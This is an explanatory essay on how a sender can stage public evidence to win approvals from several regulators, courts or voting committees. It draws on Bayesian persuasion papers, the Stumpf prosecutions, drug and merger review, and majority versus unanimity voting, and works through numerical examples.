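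The US Supreme Court recounts what followed in *Bradshaw v. Stumpf* (2005, reproduced by FindLaw). Stumpf pleaded guilty to aggravated murder. At his sentencing hearing, the prosecutor argued that Stumpf had shot Mrs Stout, and a three-judge panel agreed and sentenced him to death. Wesley was still resisting extradition from Texas. When Wesley came to trial, the same prosecutor had a new witness, a cellmate who testified that Wesley had admitted firing the shots. *Can Prosecutors Put the Same Gun in the Hands of More Than One Shooter?* (The Marshall Project, 2017) quotes both arguments, made seven months apart. In each, the prosecutor said that the defendant had shot Mrs Stout four times so as to leave no witness.

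The prosecutor won both murder convictions but only one of the two death sentences he asked for. Wesley's jury gave him life with the possibility of parole, although Khantadze and colleagues write that the courts upheld both death sentences. The convictions did not conflict, because Ohio law also allows a murder conviction for an accomplice who intended the death, but the identity of the shooter mattered for the sentences. Wesley's lawyer told the jury that the prosecutor had already blamed Stumpf, so the earlier argument was public in the way the theorem requires, and it may have helped save Wesley's life.

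The case fits the model less well in other respects. The prosecutor did not plan the sequence. The delay came from the extradition, and the cellmate's evidence did not exist when the panel sentenced Stumpf. The first decision was also not strictly final, because Stumpf went back to the panel with the cellmate's testimony, according to the Sixth Circuit's *Stumpf v. Robinson* (2013). One judge remarked that finding Stumpf to be only an accomplice "may very well have had an effect" on the sentence. The prosecutor now pointed to evidence against the same testimony he had presented at Wesley's trial, and the panel left the sentence in place. After years of appeals, the Sixth Circuit upheld it by nine votes to eight, with the majority reasoning that the Ohio courts had weighed all the available evidence, including the cellmate's.

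Such prosecutions are not rare, though nobody knows how common they are. The Marshall Project found more than four dozen cases in which the defence argued on appeal that prosecutors had told conflicting stories. *Doubling Down* (Anthony-North, 2022) reports that at least 29 people were sentenced to death in such cases, and that states have executed seven of them. Khantadze and colleagues cite this as at least 29 similar death sentences, but the figure counts cases in which the defence alleged an inconsistency, whether or not a court agreed.

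Several of the cases The Marshall Project describes look more like private reports than staged ones. In Torrance, California, a prosecutor tried two men on successive days for firing the same bullet. Each had his own jury, and the prosecutor later explained that the juries had heard different witnesses. In Mississippi, a judge stopped a defendant from telling the jury what the prosecutor had argued at an earlier trial. In St. Louis, a prosecutor named one man as the second robber at one trial and a different man at the next, and changed his witnesses to match. The judge at the later trial knew that two other men had been convicted, but she didn't know what evidence had been used against them. After reading the transcripts, she threw out the conviction from her own court.

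A prosecutor does not need the theorem if the second court has not seen the first court's evidence, because he can come close to the private-report benchmark without it. The theorem fits regulators better, because they can often see what a company gave an earlier regulator.

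## Whom does the sender approach first?

The theorem guarantees that some order of evaluators helps the sender, but he still has to find it. Khantadze and colleagues give a rule for evaluators who can only approve or refuse and who are "aligned", meaning that each would approve if she knew her product was acceptable and that good news about one product is never bad news about another. The sender should start with the evaluator whose threshold lies closest above her prior, then approach the next closest, and so on. According to their Corollary 1, this order attains the private-report benchmark, so the sender does no worse by reporting in public.

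The rule ranks evaluators by how far their prior is from the belief they require, not by how strict they are. An agency that starts at 0.85 and needs 0.9 comes before one that starts at 0.3 and needs 0.6. If all the evaluators ask the same question, they share a prior, so the sender approaches the most lenient first.

### What the wrong order costs

For the 240 medicines reviewed at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the sender won 350 approvals with the lenient agency first. If the strict agency goes first, the sender can win its 150 approvals only by publishing a report that exposes the other 90 medicines as bad. The lenient agency reads that report too, so it approves only 150. The total falls to 300, and the average falls from 1.458 to 1.25 approvals per medicine. A weaker first report doesn't help, because the strict agency would refuse approval.

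The same thing happens with more agencies. Suppose three agencies with thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 review 720 medicines, half of them good. The best the sender can do in each order is:

| Order of decisions | Approvals at 0.6 | Approvals at 0.8 | Approvals at 0.9 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.9 | 600 | 450 | 400 | 1,450 |
| 0.6, 0.9, 0.8 | 600 | 400 | 400 | 1,400 |
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.9 | 450 | 450 | 400 | 1,300 |
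| 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | 400 | 450 | 400 | 1,250 |
| 0.9 first, then either | 400 | 400 | 400 | 1,200 |

An agency never approves more medicines than a stricter agency that decided before it. The sender reaches the benchmark of 1,450 only by approaching the agencies in order from most lenient to strictest.

Khantadze and colleagues prove the rule for identical answers and only sketch the argument for imperfectly correlated ones. The sketch is sound for two evaluators. Evidence about one question moves the belief about the other question by at most the same amount, so persuading the evaluator closer to her threshold cannot push the other evaluator past hers.

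The rule can fail with three evaluators. Suppose two agencies each review one part of a device, and a third reviews the whole device, which is acceptable only if both parts are good. Each part is good with probability 0.8, independently of the other, so the device is acceptable with probability 0.64. The part agencies each require a probability of 0.9, and the device agency requires 0.75. Each part agency is therefore 0.1 from its threshold and the device agency is 0.11 from its own, so the rule puts the part agencies first.

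Of 225 such devices, 144 are acceptable. With private reports, the device agency would approve 192, including 48 defective ones. Each part agency would approve 200, including 20 with a bad part, and would know that the part was bad in the other 25. If both part agencies decide first and in public, at most 40 defective devices can escape detection, fewer than the 48 that the benchmark requires. The sender can reach the benchmark by letting the device agency decide first, although that agency is the furthest from its threshold.

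### When no fixed order is good enough

The best private report leaves an evaluator at one of two beliefs, called targets. The targets are 0 and 0.6 for the lenient agency, whose threshold is 0.6, and 0 and 0.8 for the strict agency, whose threshold is 0.8. The lenient agency's range lies inside the strict agency's range. The sender can therefore bring the shared belief to 0 or 0.6, let the lenient agency decide, and still bring the strict agency to its own targets afterward.

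Proposition 1 of Khantadze and colleagues states this condition exactly for perfectly correlated answers. One ranking orders the evaluators by how far the prior lies below their upper targets, and a second orders them by how far it lies above their lower targets. A fixed order attains the benchmark if and only if the two rankings agree, and the sender may break ties however he likes. When the medicine agencies all start below their thresholds, their lower targets are all 0, so they tie in the second ranking and the two rankings always agree.

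The proposition also covers evaluators with more than two options, whose lower targets may be above 0. An agency that can ban, restrict or allow a product might have targets of 0.3 and 0.7. With a prior of 0.5, the sender could approach it before an agency with targets of 0.2 and 0.8. If the other agency's targets were 0.2 and 0.6, neither range would contain the other, and no fixed order would reach the benchmark.

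The pesticide agencies have this problem. Let the shared belief be the probability that the pesticide breaks down, with a prior of 0.5:

| Agency | Lower target | Upper target | Distance down | Distance up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm (wants a pesticide that lasts) | 0.2 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Water (wants one that breaks down) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The prior is closer to the farm agency's lower target and to the water agency's upper one. Whichever agency decides first, the best report for that agency sometimes moves the belief past the other's nearer target. This conflict always arises when two evaluators want opposite answers, unless one of them demands certainty or would approve on the prior alone.

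### Letting the results choose the order

The sender can avoid the conflict if he doesn't have to fix the order in advance. Suppose he first publishes a test that divides 160 pesticides into two groups of 80. In the first group, 64 last and 16 break down, and in the second the numbers are reversed. He asks the farm agency to decide on the first group and the water agency on the second. Each is exactly 80 per cent sure of the answer it wants, so each approves all 80.

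The sender then turns to the agency he told to wait. Among the 80 pesticides that the farm agency has approved, a second test selects the 16 that break down and 4 that last. The water agency is 80 per cent sure that each of these 20 breaks down, so it approves them. In the other group, the same step wins 20 more approvals from the farm agency. The total is 200 approvals, or 1.25 per pesticide, which equals the benchmark. The best fixed order won 185, or 1.156 per pesticide.

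This is an instance of what Khantadze and colleagues call the Pacman procedure, which works for any number of evaluators and any correlation, as long as each question has two possible answers:

1. For each evaluator who has not yet decided, measure the distance from her current belief to the nearer of her two targets. An evaluator who is already at a target decides immediately.
2. Find the evaluator with the smallest distance, and publish a test of her question that moves her belief up or down by exactly that distance, with equal chances.
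3. If her belief has reached a target, ask her to decide. Otherwise, tell everyone to wait.
4. Repeat until everyone has decided.

No evaluator's belief can jump past a target. The test moves the other beliefs by at most the distance it moves the chosen one, and every other evaluator has at least that much room on both sides. Each round also has at least an even chance of producing a decision, so the procedure takes two rounds per evaluator on average, at most. (The sender can shorten it by combining any result that leads to no decision with the next one.)

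Each evaluator therefore decides at one of her targets. By the averaging rule, she ends at each target as often as she would under the best private report, so the sender earns the full benchmark.

The order matters less here than how much the sender discloses at each step. A sender who publishes too much at once can move an evaluator past a target, and he cannot take the evidence back.

### More than two possible answers

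Small steps are not always enough if a medicine may be effective, useless or harmful, because a belief about three possibilities is a point in a triangle rather than on a line. The best private report moves an evaluator's belief from the prior in one of two opposite directions, and different evaluators may need different directions. Khantadze and colleagues conclude in Proposition 3 that even a flexible order misses the benchmark except in special cases. Staging still beats a joint report under the conditions described earlier, and the evaluator who accepts the widest range of evidence should still go first.

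Suppose 12 of 60 medicines are effective, 24 are useless and 24 are harmful. A safety agency will approve a group of medicines with the same published results only if the group has at least one effective medicine for every useless one and another two for every harmful one. A health insurer is stricter and more concerned about paying for useless medicines. It requires at least four effective medicines for every useless one and another three for every harmful one.

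With private reports, the safety agency would approve the 12 effective medicines and 12 useless ones, and the insurer the 12 effective ones and 4 harmful ones, for a total of 40 approvals. With public reports, the report that wins the most approvals from the agency also reveals every harmful medicine to the insurer, which can then approve only the 12 effective medicines and 3 useless ones. That brings the total to 39. If the first report let some harmful medicines through, the sender would lose more approvals from the agency than he gained from the insurer, so 39 is the most he can win with public reports, even with a flexible order.

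The shortfall depends on the evaluators disagreeing about which mistake is worse, so it is less general than Proposition 3 claims. If the insurer counted a useless medicine three times and a harmful one four times, the sender's best private report to it would pass the 12 effective medicines and 4 useless ones. The sender could choose those 16 from the 24 that the safety agency had approved and win all 40 approvals. This would still hold if the numbers changed slightly, so it is not a special case. The proof of Proposition 3 assumes that an evaluator must hold a single belief whenever she refuses, but the sender loses nothing if the evaluator refuses for different reasons in different cases.

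### Who sets the order in practice

The flexible procedure is hard to follow in real institutions. Khantadze and colleagues note that a company may have to decide where to apply first before it starts collecting evidence, and that in litigation, discovery happens only after a party files a motion. They suggest the procedure better describes a sender who does not produce the evidence but can time the decisions. For example, a company could follow safety data as they accumulate and ask each agency for a decision when the data are just good enough for that agency. This only works if the data accumulate gradually, because one dramatic result could move several agencies past their targets.

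Companies that merge across borders often have some control over the order in which they notify competition authorities. In *Challenges and sources of divergence in cross-border merger review*, a background note for the OECD, García Pabón and Hogg (2024) explain that some countries require notification within a set time after the companies reach an agreement, while others are more flexible about timing. Companies may file first where they expect a quick and favourable decision, or where they expect a long and difficult review. They often start with the United States and the European Union.

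The rule of approaching the most lenient authority first concerns the order of decisions, so a company can file with a difficult authority first and still follow the rule, since a long review that starts first may finish last. Merger authorities can also impose conditions, such as the sale of part of a business, and later authorities often rely on the conditions that an earlier one accepted. The model leaves out such bargaining, so the filing order alone is weak evidence that companies are staging disclosure as the theory recommends.

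For medicines, the importing country's rules often determine which regulator a company approaches first. Many countries ask for a certificate of pharmaceutical product, in which a foreign regulator vouches for the medicine. Using 2018 data, Rodier, Bujar and colleagues (2020) found in *Use of the Certificate for Pharmaceutical Products (CPP)* that 16 of the 18 emerging markets they examined required the certificate for at least some new drugs. Ten required it with the application, and the other six accepted it later, provided it arrived before approval. US authorities had issued the certificate for 66 per cent of the 173 new drugs in the companies' data. Practice was looser than the written rules. In Brazil, for example, 12 of 22 new drugs did not need a certificate.

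Such a rule imposes the worst order for the company if the foreign regulator is stricter and both regulators ask the same question. The company may still be able to choose which foreign regulator goes first. *An evaluation of the Caribbean regulatory system centralized assessment process for medicines* describes how the Caribbean regulator reviewed only products already approved by at least one of ten designated reference authorities. These included the US, European, Cuban and Colombian agencies.

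## What do evaluators lose, and what if they can wait or withdraw?

Khantadze and colleagues measure what the sender earns and leave the evaluators' payoffs unspecified, but a threshold implies a payoff. An agency with a threshold of 0.6 is indifferent when six medicines in ten are good, so the harm from four bad approvals must equal the benefit from six good ones. We can set its gain from approving a good medicine at 0.4, its loss from approving a bad one at 0.6, and the value of a refusal at zero. If the agency believes a medicine is good with probability p, approving it then gives an average surplus of p − 0.6. The article contains no surplus figures, so those below are new calculations that apply this definition to its examples and to variations on them.

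### The price of an early decision

For the 240 medicines, half of them good, that two agencies review at thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8, the results are:

| | Joint report | Staged reports |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines the lenient agency approves | 150 | 200 |
| Bad medicines among them | 30 | 80 |
| Chance that a medicine is bad and the lenient agency approves it | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Lenient agency's surplus per medicine | 0.125 | 0 |
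| Strict agency's surplus per medicine | 0 | 0 |

The percentages are shares of all 240 medicines. The lenient agency approves a quarter of the bad medicines under the joint report and two thirds under staging.

Under the joint report, the lenient agency approves 150 of 240 medicines at a belief of 0.8, which is 0.2 more than it needs, so its surplus averages 0.125 per medicine. Staging adds 50 approvals, all of bad medicines, and each is a loss of 0.6 to the agency. Together these losses equal the whole surplus, so the agency is no better off than if it had refused every medicine without reading any report. The strict agency approves at a belief of exactly 0.8 either way, which is the minimum it needs, so it has no surplus to lose. If the sender published the plain truth, the surplus would be 0.2 for the lenient agency and 0.1 for the strict one.

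The lenient agency gets a surplus under the joint report because the sender has to produce evidence strong enough to persuade the strict agency, and the lenient agency sees it too. Private reports would leave both agencies with no surplus, because each would approve at exactly its threshold. Staging also leaves evaluators with no surplus whenever it reaches the private-report benchmark and all of them would refuse on the prior.

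For the pesticides, the comparison depends on which joint report the sender would have chosen. The truth and a vaguer report both win him one approval per pesticide, but the truth gives each agency a surplus of 0.1 and the vaguer report gives them nothing. The best staged reports in a fixed order give the farm agency nothing and the water agency 0.075, because the water agency learns for certain that 60 of the 160 pesticides break down. So staging leaves both agencies worse off than the truth would, but it leaves the water agency slightly better off than the vaguer report would.

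### When the joint report contains less evidence

Suppose 36 of 120 medicines are good, a prior of 0.3, and the approval thresholds are 0.4 for the lenient agency and 0.9 for the strict one. A joint report aimed at the strict agency can pass the 36 good medicines and 4 bad ones. Both agencies approve these 40, for a total of 80 approvals. A joint report aimed at the lenient agency can pass the 36 good medicines and 54 bad ones, for 90 approvals from that agency alone. The sender prefers the second report, but a medicine that passes it has only a 0.4 chance of being good, which is too low for the strict agency to approve any.

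With staged reports, the sender first wins the lenient agency's 90 approvals and then runs the stronger test for the strict agency, which approves 40, for a total of 130 approvals. Neither agency's surplus changes, since each still approves at exactly its threshold, but the public now knows that 50 of the 90 medicines are bad. A doctor who prescribes only medicines that are more likely good than not would prescribe none of them after the joint report, but 40 after the staged reports, of which 36 are good.

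A rule that made this sender publish everything at once would therefore deprive her of useful evidence. That would not happen with the 240 medicines, where both procedures produce the same final evidence and the lenient agency simply decides before seeing all of it.

### If an agency can withdraw its approval

Suppose the lenient agency, which is reviewing the 240 medicines, can cancel the 50 approvals that the second report proves wrong. Let d be the share of an approval's value that the sender collects before the cancellation. The same share of the harm occurs by then, and the agency can also approve later what it first refused, so at each date it acts on its current belief. The sender keeps the full value of 300 approvals and a share d of the value of 50 more, so he earns 1.25 + 0.208d per medicine.

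If withdrawal is free and immediate, d is zero and he earns no more from staging than from the joint report. If d is one half, he earns 1.354, and if the agency acts too late to matter, he earns the full 1.458. The time before a withdrawal is a poor guide to d, because a product that makes most of its money in its first months can have a high d even if the agency acts within a year.

Letting evaluators withdraw approval quickly can also discourage the sender from running the second test. In the example with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9, that test gains him 40 approvals from the strict agency but leads the lenient one to cancel 50. He gets 80 + 50d if he runs it and 90 if he stops after the first report, so he runs it only if d is above 0.2. The lenient agency is therefore better off when withdrawal is slightly slower. At d = 0.25 the sender runs the test and the agency's surplus is 0.125, while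 at d = 0.1 he doesn't and its surplus is zero.

The results change again if the agency must decide at once and can later withdraw an approval but not reverse a refusal. At d = 0.5, the lenient agency would rather approve all 240 medicines without evidence and cancel 90 of them after the strict agency's report than refuse them all for good. The power to withdraw would reduce the sender's earnings only slightly, from 1.458 per medicine when approvals are final to about 1.44.

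Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, find a similar effect in a model where nobody learns an activity's true consequences until a firm undertakes it. The regulator should sometimes allow an activity it expects to do more harm than good if undoing it is cheap, because the regulator can learn the consequences and reverse course. It should block such an activity at the start if undoing it is expensive.

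In Ottaviani and Wickelgren's model, the regulator reverses an activity already under way only if the future harm exceeds the cost of reversal. In the medicine example, the lenient agency loses a further 0.6 × (1 − d) if it leaves a bad approval in place after the second report. If cancelling costs more than that, the agency lets the approval stand and the sender keeps his full gain from staging. A firm therefore has a reason to make reversal costly. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which bought WhatsApp in 2014 after American and European authorities approved the deal, and later began to integrate the two platforms, making a breakup more expensive.

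They also show that the threat of reversal can stop firms from proposing activities that would be profitable and, on average, good for society. A regulator may then do better by promising not to reopen its decisions, or to reopen them only for serious harm. Such a promise restores some of the finality that makes staged disclosure worthwhile. This drawback does not arise in their model because it has only one regulator.

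### If an agency can wait

Suppose instead that approvals are final but, unlike in the theorem, the lenient agency may postpone its decision until the second report. At a belief of 0.6, approving immediately is worth nothing to it. If it waits, three medicines in four pass the second test, and approving each of those is worth 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth 0.15 per medicine, and the agency waits unless it loses more than that from the delay. That would be a large loss, more than a third of the 0.4 it gains from approving a good medicine. If the delay causes no loss, both agencies decide on the same evidence and the sender is back to 1.25.

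When waiting has an intermediate cost, the sender can still gain by making the first report more convincing. If waiting costs the agency 0.075 per medicine, the agency will approve immediately at a belief of 0.7, because approving now is worth 0.1 and waiting is also worth 0.1 (0.175 minus the cost of 0.075). The sender then earns 1.339 and the agency keeps a surplus of 0.071. They share what the agency would have gained from the joint report, minus the loss from the extra bad approvals.

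All this assumes that the second report appears on schedule and that the lenient agency expects it to. If the sender could credibly refuse to publish it until that agency had decided, the agency would gain nothing by waiting and would approve at 0.6. But refusing would also delay the strict agency's approval, so the threat may not be credible.

*Persuading the Principal to Wait* (Orlov, Skrzypacz and Zryumov, 2020) studies that expectation with a single evaluator who chooses when to take an irreversible action. Outside news arrives over time, and the sender decides when to run tests and how precise to make them. He must publish every result, but he cannot commit in advance to running or not running a test.

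If the sender wants the evaluator to act sooner than she would like, there is an equilibrium in which he reveals everything at the start. When she is close to acting, he is tempted to publish a little more evidence to tip the decision. She knows this and holds out for it, which tempts him to publish sooner, and so on. Partial evidence no longer speeds up her decision, so he must choose between full disclosure now and a long wait. If outside conditions are initially too poor for her to act even on a product she knew to be good, he reveals everything at the start in every equilibrium.

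The sender may then do worse than if he could not produce evidence, because an evaluator who would have acted immediately now waits for his results. He would therefore like to promise to stay silent. In a special case that Orlov and colleagues solve, the best plan for a sender who can keep such a promise is sometimes to run a single blurred test, much like the prosecutor's, and provide no evidence afterwards.

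Full disclosure depends on the evaluator losing almost nothing by waiting for the next piece of evidence. A regulator that meets once a quarter, or that has patients waiting for a treatment, cannot wait so easily. Deadlines also weaken the evaluator's position. In *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020), the evaluator must accept or reject an offer by a fixed date while outside information comes in, and the sender has an incentive to keep her uncertain early on and persuade her near the deadline.

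### Putting off a recall

Once a product is on the market, the sender wants the regulator to wait. Orlov and colleagues apply their model to drug recalls, where the firm wants stronger evidence of harm before a recall than the regulator does. If the firm can commit to future tests, its best plan is to stay quiet and promise to reveal everything at a later date. The regulator puts off the recall because the promised evidence is worth waiting for.

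Without commitment, the regulator believes the promise only if the firm will want to keep it when the time comes. It will if their interests are close enough, for instance if the firm itself would want to recall a harmful drug once the risk became high. Otherwise the firm releases evidence in small amounts, which Orlov and colleagues call "pipetting". The firm does nothing until the regulator is about to act, and then runs a test that will probably reassure her just enough to keep waiting.

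For example, suppose a regulator recalls a drug if the probability that it is harmful is above 0.5, and she now puts it at 0.6. The firm runs a test that either proves the drug harmful or lowers the probability to 0.5. By the averaging rule, the test proves harm in one case in five, so the drug stays on the market in the other four. The regulator gains nothing from the test, because recalling the drug at once is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to her, and the test leads to a recall worth 0.5 in one case in five, which also averages 0.1. If bad news from another source raises the probability again, the firm can run another such test.

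The model of Orlov and colleagues predicts that firms will voluntarily recall seemingly safe drugs when a late but thorough test goes badly, and that regulators will force recalls of drugs they already suspect. It also predicts that trials a firm outsources to a research company will be more informative than its own but come later, because outsourcing works as a commitment. Their evidence for the account of drug recalls is anecdotal. They suggest that a long run of inconclusive tests may be a sign of trouble, which a regulator could check without knowing the firm's motives.

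Later work casts some doubt on how much the missing commitment matters. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (2024) finds that a sender who does not mind delay can do as well as if he could commit to future tests, provided he chooses carefully what to reveal along the way, since just telling the evaluator to keep waiting is not always enough.

### When evidence costs money

An agency that can demand more evidence may end up with less, because the sender can give up. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) adds this possibility to the single-evaluator problem. The sender pays for research as he goes, and the public results gradually move beliefs up or down. He stops when he has enough evidence to win approval, or when his prospects are too poor to justify the cost of more research.

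They compare three arrangements. In the first, the sender may ask for approval only once, and the evaluator must say yes or no. He stops researching as soon as the belief reaches her threshold for approval, so she gets no surplus. As the costs of research and delay shrink to zero, the sender's payoff approaches the prosecutor's, even though the sender never committed to a test.

In the second arrangement, the evaluator can wait for more research before approving. She approves only once her belief is above her threshold, because at the threshold she loses nothing by waiting and further evidence might help. But a higher standard makes success less likely and takes more research to meet, so the sender gives up sooner when results are bad.

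Some invented stopping points show the trade-off. Take 200 products, half of them good, and an evaluator with a threshold of 0.6:

| Sender's stopping points | Good approved | Bad approved | Good abandoned | Evaluator's surplus per product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up at 0.2, wins approval at 0.6 | 90 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| Gives up at 0.3, wins approval at 0.8 | 64 | 16 | 36 | 0.08 |

The evaluator is better off with the higher standard, even though it keeps 26 more good products off the market. She may be stricter than someone who weighed both sides' interests, because she doesn't pay for the research or count the sender's profits.

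In the third arrangement, she announces a standard in advance and keeps to it. Henry and Ottaviani show that she should set it above her threshold but below what she would demand if she could always ask for more evidence. Lowering the standard slightly from that higher level does her little harm, and the sender responds by continuing research he would otherwise have dropped. Both are better off than in the second arrangement.

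If research and delay cost nothing, an evaluator who can commit to a standard learns the full truth, while the single-request arrangement lets too many bad products through. If the costs are high enough, society as a whole does better with a single request from the sender than with an evaluator who commits to a standard. Henry and Ottaviani relate the arrangements to American drug regulation. From 1905, a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but could not ask for more research. After 1938, the FDA could demand further evidence, and after 1962 it could set standards before testing began.

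Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, extend the analysis to cases where learning continues after approval and enough bad news leads to withdrawal. They conclude that where regulators require approval in advance, the standard should be lenient.

These models have one evaluator, who must give the sender a reason to keep testing. A lenient agency that decides alongside a stricter one is in a better position, because the sender already needs more evidence to satisfy the stricter agency. The lenient agency can wait for that evidence without lowering its own standard, unless the sender was counting on revenue from the early approval to pay for the later tests.

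## Does staging help when the evaluators decide together?

In the earlier examples, each agency ruled on its own question and did not care how the others ruled. But many approvals are collective. A board votes on a merger, and a product that needs two licences cannot go on sale with one. *Consensus building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) gives the example of Airbus, which had to win over its own board and several governments to build the A380, and then had to persuade airlines to buy it and airports to invest in handling it. Such a sender gains nothing from one approval unless enough other evaluators also approve, so each evaluator has reason to consider when her own vote will matter.

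An evaluator is pivotal if her vote changes the collective decision. When everyone must agree, she is pivotal only if all the others approve, because otherwise the proposal fails whatever she does. She should therefore vote as if all the others will approve, and consider what their approval would imply about the product. Economists call this strategic voting, as opposed to sincere voting, in which an evaluator considers only her own evidence.

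### Why unanimity cancels the gain

The pesticide example shows how this reasoning affects staged reports. In the best fixed order, both agencies approved 25 of the 160 pesticides, of which 20 broke down and only 5 lasted.

If a pesticide can go on sale only when both agencies approve it, the farm agency's vote matters only for those 25. The agency needs to be 80 per cent sure that a pesticide lasts to approve it, but can be only 20 per cent sure, so it should refuse. If it thinks ahead in this way, the sender gets no pesticides onto the market, as with a joint report, whereas he would get 25 if it voted sincerely.

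In the example with 240 medicines, staging gained the sender only 50 extra approvals, all from the lenient agency. If a medicine needs approval from both agencies, these don't help him, because the strict agency refuses all 50 medicines.

Khantadze and colleagues prove that, in general, if all evaluators must approve and all of them think ahead, the sender does exactly as well with the best joint report as with the best staged procedure. Their proof merges the stages one at a time, but the argument can also be made in one step. Suppose we mark the cases in which a staged plan ends with every evaluator approving. The sender could instead publish one report that states only whether a case is marked. Each evaluator was already voting on the assumption that all the others would approve, so she is still willing to approve the marked cases.

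Bardhi and Guo (2018), in *Modes of persuasion toward unanimous consent*, find that the order of the voters doesn't matter either, and that the sender does equally well whether the voters see their evidence in public or in private. So the choice between joint, staged and private reports makes no difference when approval must be unanimous, though it matters a lot when evaluators decide separately.

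### Building a majority in stages

The result changes if a majority is enough. Khantadze and colleagues give an example with three committee members. The first two want the same kind of proposal, and the third wants the opposite kind. The prior is 0.5, and the members' thresholds are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8. With a joint report, the sender can win a majority only with the first two members. He needs to raise their belief to 0.8, which he can do with probability 5/8.

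With staged reports he can do it with probability 5/7. Over 168 proposals, half of each kind, the results are:

| Published results | Kind that members 1 and 2 want | Kind that member 3 wants | Total | Who votes yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, then first group | 80 | 20 | 100 | Members 1 and 2 |
| Pass, then second group | 4 | 16 | 20 | Members 1 and 3 |
| Fail | 0 | 48 | 48 | Member 3 only |
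| Total | 84 | 84 | 168 | |

The first report passes 120 proposals, and member 1 votes for all of them because 84 of the 120, or 70 per cent, are the kind she wants. The second report then divides the 120 so that either member 2 or member 3 is 80 per cent sure and casts the second vote. The committee adopts all 120, compared with 105 after the best joint report.

Member 1 considers how the others will vote and still votes yes. Without her, a proposal would need the votes of both member 2 and member 3, who want opposite things. Her vote therefore decides all 120 cases, and the later votes give her no reason to revise her estimate of 70 per cent. Under unanimity, someone else would select the cases in which her vote counted.

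Surplus is measured as it was for the medicine agencies, so a member with threshold t gains 1 − t from a good decision and loses t from a bad one. Over the 168 proposals, staging lowers member 1's surplus from 10.5 to 0 and member 2's from 0 to −12, and raises member 3's from −63 to −60. Under staging, member 2 would be better off if the committee refused everything, because it adopts 20 proposals over her objection and 16 of them are bad for her. A sender who needs only a majority can impose losses on the members whose votes he doesn't need, which he could not do to an agency deciding for itself.

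### One public report, several coalitions

A sender can sometimes exploit a majority rule without staging disclosure. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies a politician who designs a public test of a policy before a vote. In the first example, three voters decide by majority on a policy that benefits only one of them, and each is equally likely to be the winner. The winner gains 1.1 and the others lose 1 each. Without evidence, every voter expects to lose 0.3, so they all reject the policy. If the politician revealed the winner, the two losers would reject it.

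The politician does best with a joint report that names one of the losers. Each of the other two voters then has an even chance of being the winner, expects to gain 0.05, and votes yes. The policy always passes, so staging can't improve on the joint report, and each voter loses 0.3 on average. Pivotal reasoning doesn't protect the voters because they have all seen the same report, so a voter learns nothing about the policy from imagining how the others will vote.

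More generally, if approval requires k of n votes and k is less than n, at most k − 1 voters can be better off with the politician's test than with no test. If k voters were better off, he could weaken the evidence slightly, keep their votes and pass the policy more often. Under simple majority rule, a majority of voters therefore gain nothing or lose. Under unanimity, nobody loses, because each voter can veto the policy.

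Voters can lose even if they would all agree once they knew the facts. Here is an invented example. Of 100 products, 20 are good, 10 have a slight flaw and 70 have a serious flaw. Three committee members get these payoffs from adopting a product:

| Member | Good | Slightly flawed | Seriously flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −1 | −4 |
| B | +2 | −4 | −5 |
| C | +10 | −1 | −2 |

All three evaluators want only the good products, but C would accept a random product, so under majority rule the sender needs just one more vote. His best report picks out two groups. A is just willing to accept products from the first group, which contains 10 good products and the 10 slightly flawed ones. B is just willing to accept products from the second, which contains 10 good products and 4 seriously flawed ones. The committee adopts all 34 products, on which A loses 6 in total and B loses 20.

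If all three had to agree, the sender would do best to pass the 20 good products and the 10 slightly flawed ones. A would gain 10, B would break even, and C's total would rise from 182 to 190. Alonso and Câmara prove that if voters would agree under full information and rank the possible facts in the same order, every voter is at least as well off under unanimity as under any other voting rule. Unanimity helps them because it forces the sender to produce better evidence.

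When the voters agree less, the case for unanimity is weaker. As long as a majority would reject the proposal without evidence, at least a majority still do no worse under unanimity than under simple majority. If a majority would accept it without evidence, they may prefer to keep simple majority rule, since unanimity could block a proposal they want.

The voters could do better still by agreeing to reject anything less than a fully revealing test. But this agreement would be harder to enforce than a voting rule. After a very informative test, most voters would want to break it, and the minority would struggle to prove in court that the evidence had been inadequate.

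Alonso and Câmara also let the politician speak through an endorser who privately sees the facts. If the politician can choose any endorser, he can do as well as with his best test, and he picks someone less biased towards the policy than he is but more biased than the voters.

### Private evidence and a majority

Private evidence gives the sender even more power over a majority. Bardhi and Guo show that if he can tailor each member's evidence to all the facts, he can make approval practically certain under any voting rule that doesn't require unanimity.

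Their simplest case has two regulators, either of whom can approve the project alone. Without further information, each would refuse it. The sender makes private recommendations according to a rule they both know, and nearly always recommends approval to both, whatever the facts. This works because of the exceptions. When the project is good for both regulators, he recommends approval to only the first 1 time in 100, and to only the second equally often. Otherwise, he makes each of these recommendations only 1 time in 10,000.

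A regulator who receives a recommendation to approve knows that her vote matters only if the other regulator received a recommendation to refuse. In that rare event, the project is very probably good for both. If the four possible combinations of facts are equally likely, she can be about 98 per cent sure that the project is good for her, so she approves. To keep recommendations to refuse believable, the sender also recommends refusal to both regulators 1 time in 100 when the project is bad for both and 1 time in 10,000 otherwise.

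With these numbers, the project passes 99 per cent of the time even when it is bad for both regulators. The sender can get as close to certainty as he likes by making the exceptions rarer. Reasoning about when its vote is pivotal protected the farm agency under unanimity, but here such reasoning works against the regulators because the sender controls what a regulator can infer from being pivotal.

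The scheme depends on the regulators reasoning about an event that almost never happens and not comparing recommendations. Bardhi and Guo note that if the regulators can talk before voting, there is still an equilibrium in which they tell each other nothing useful and follow the sender's advice. If they would all agree after pooling what they know, there is also an equilibrium in which they pool it honestly. Kerman, Herings and Karos (2020), in *Persuading Strategic Voters*, give another reason to doubt that such a vote constrains the sender much. When unanimity isn't required, under the sender's best scheme among those that make sincere voting an equilibrium, no single vote could ever change the outcome.

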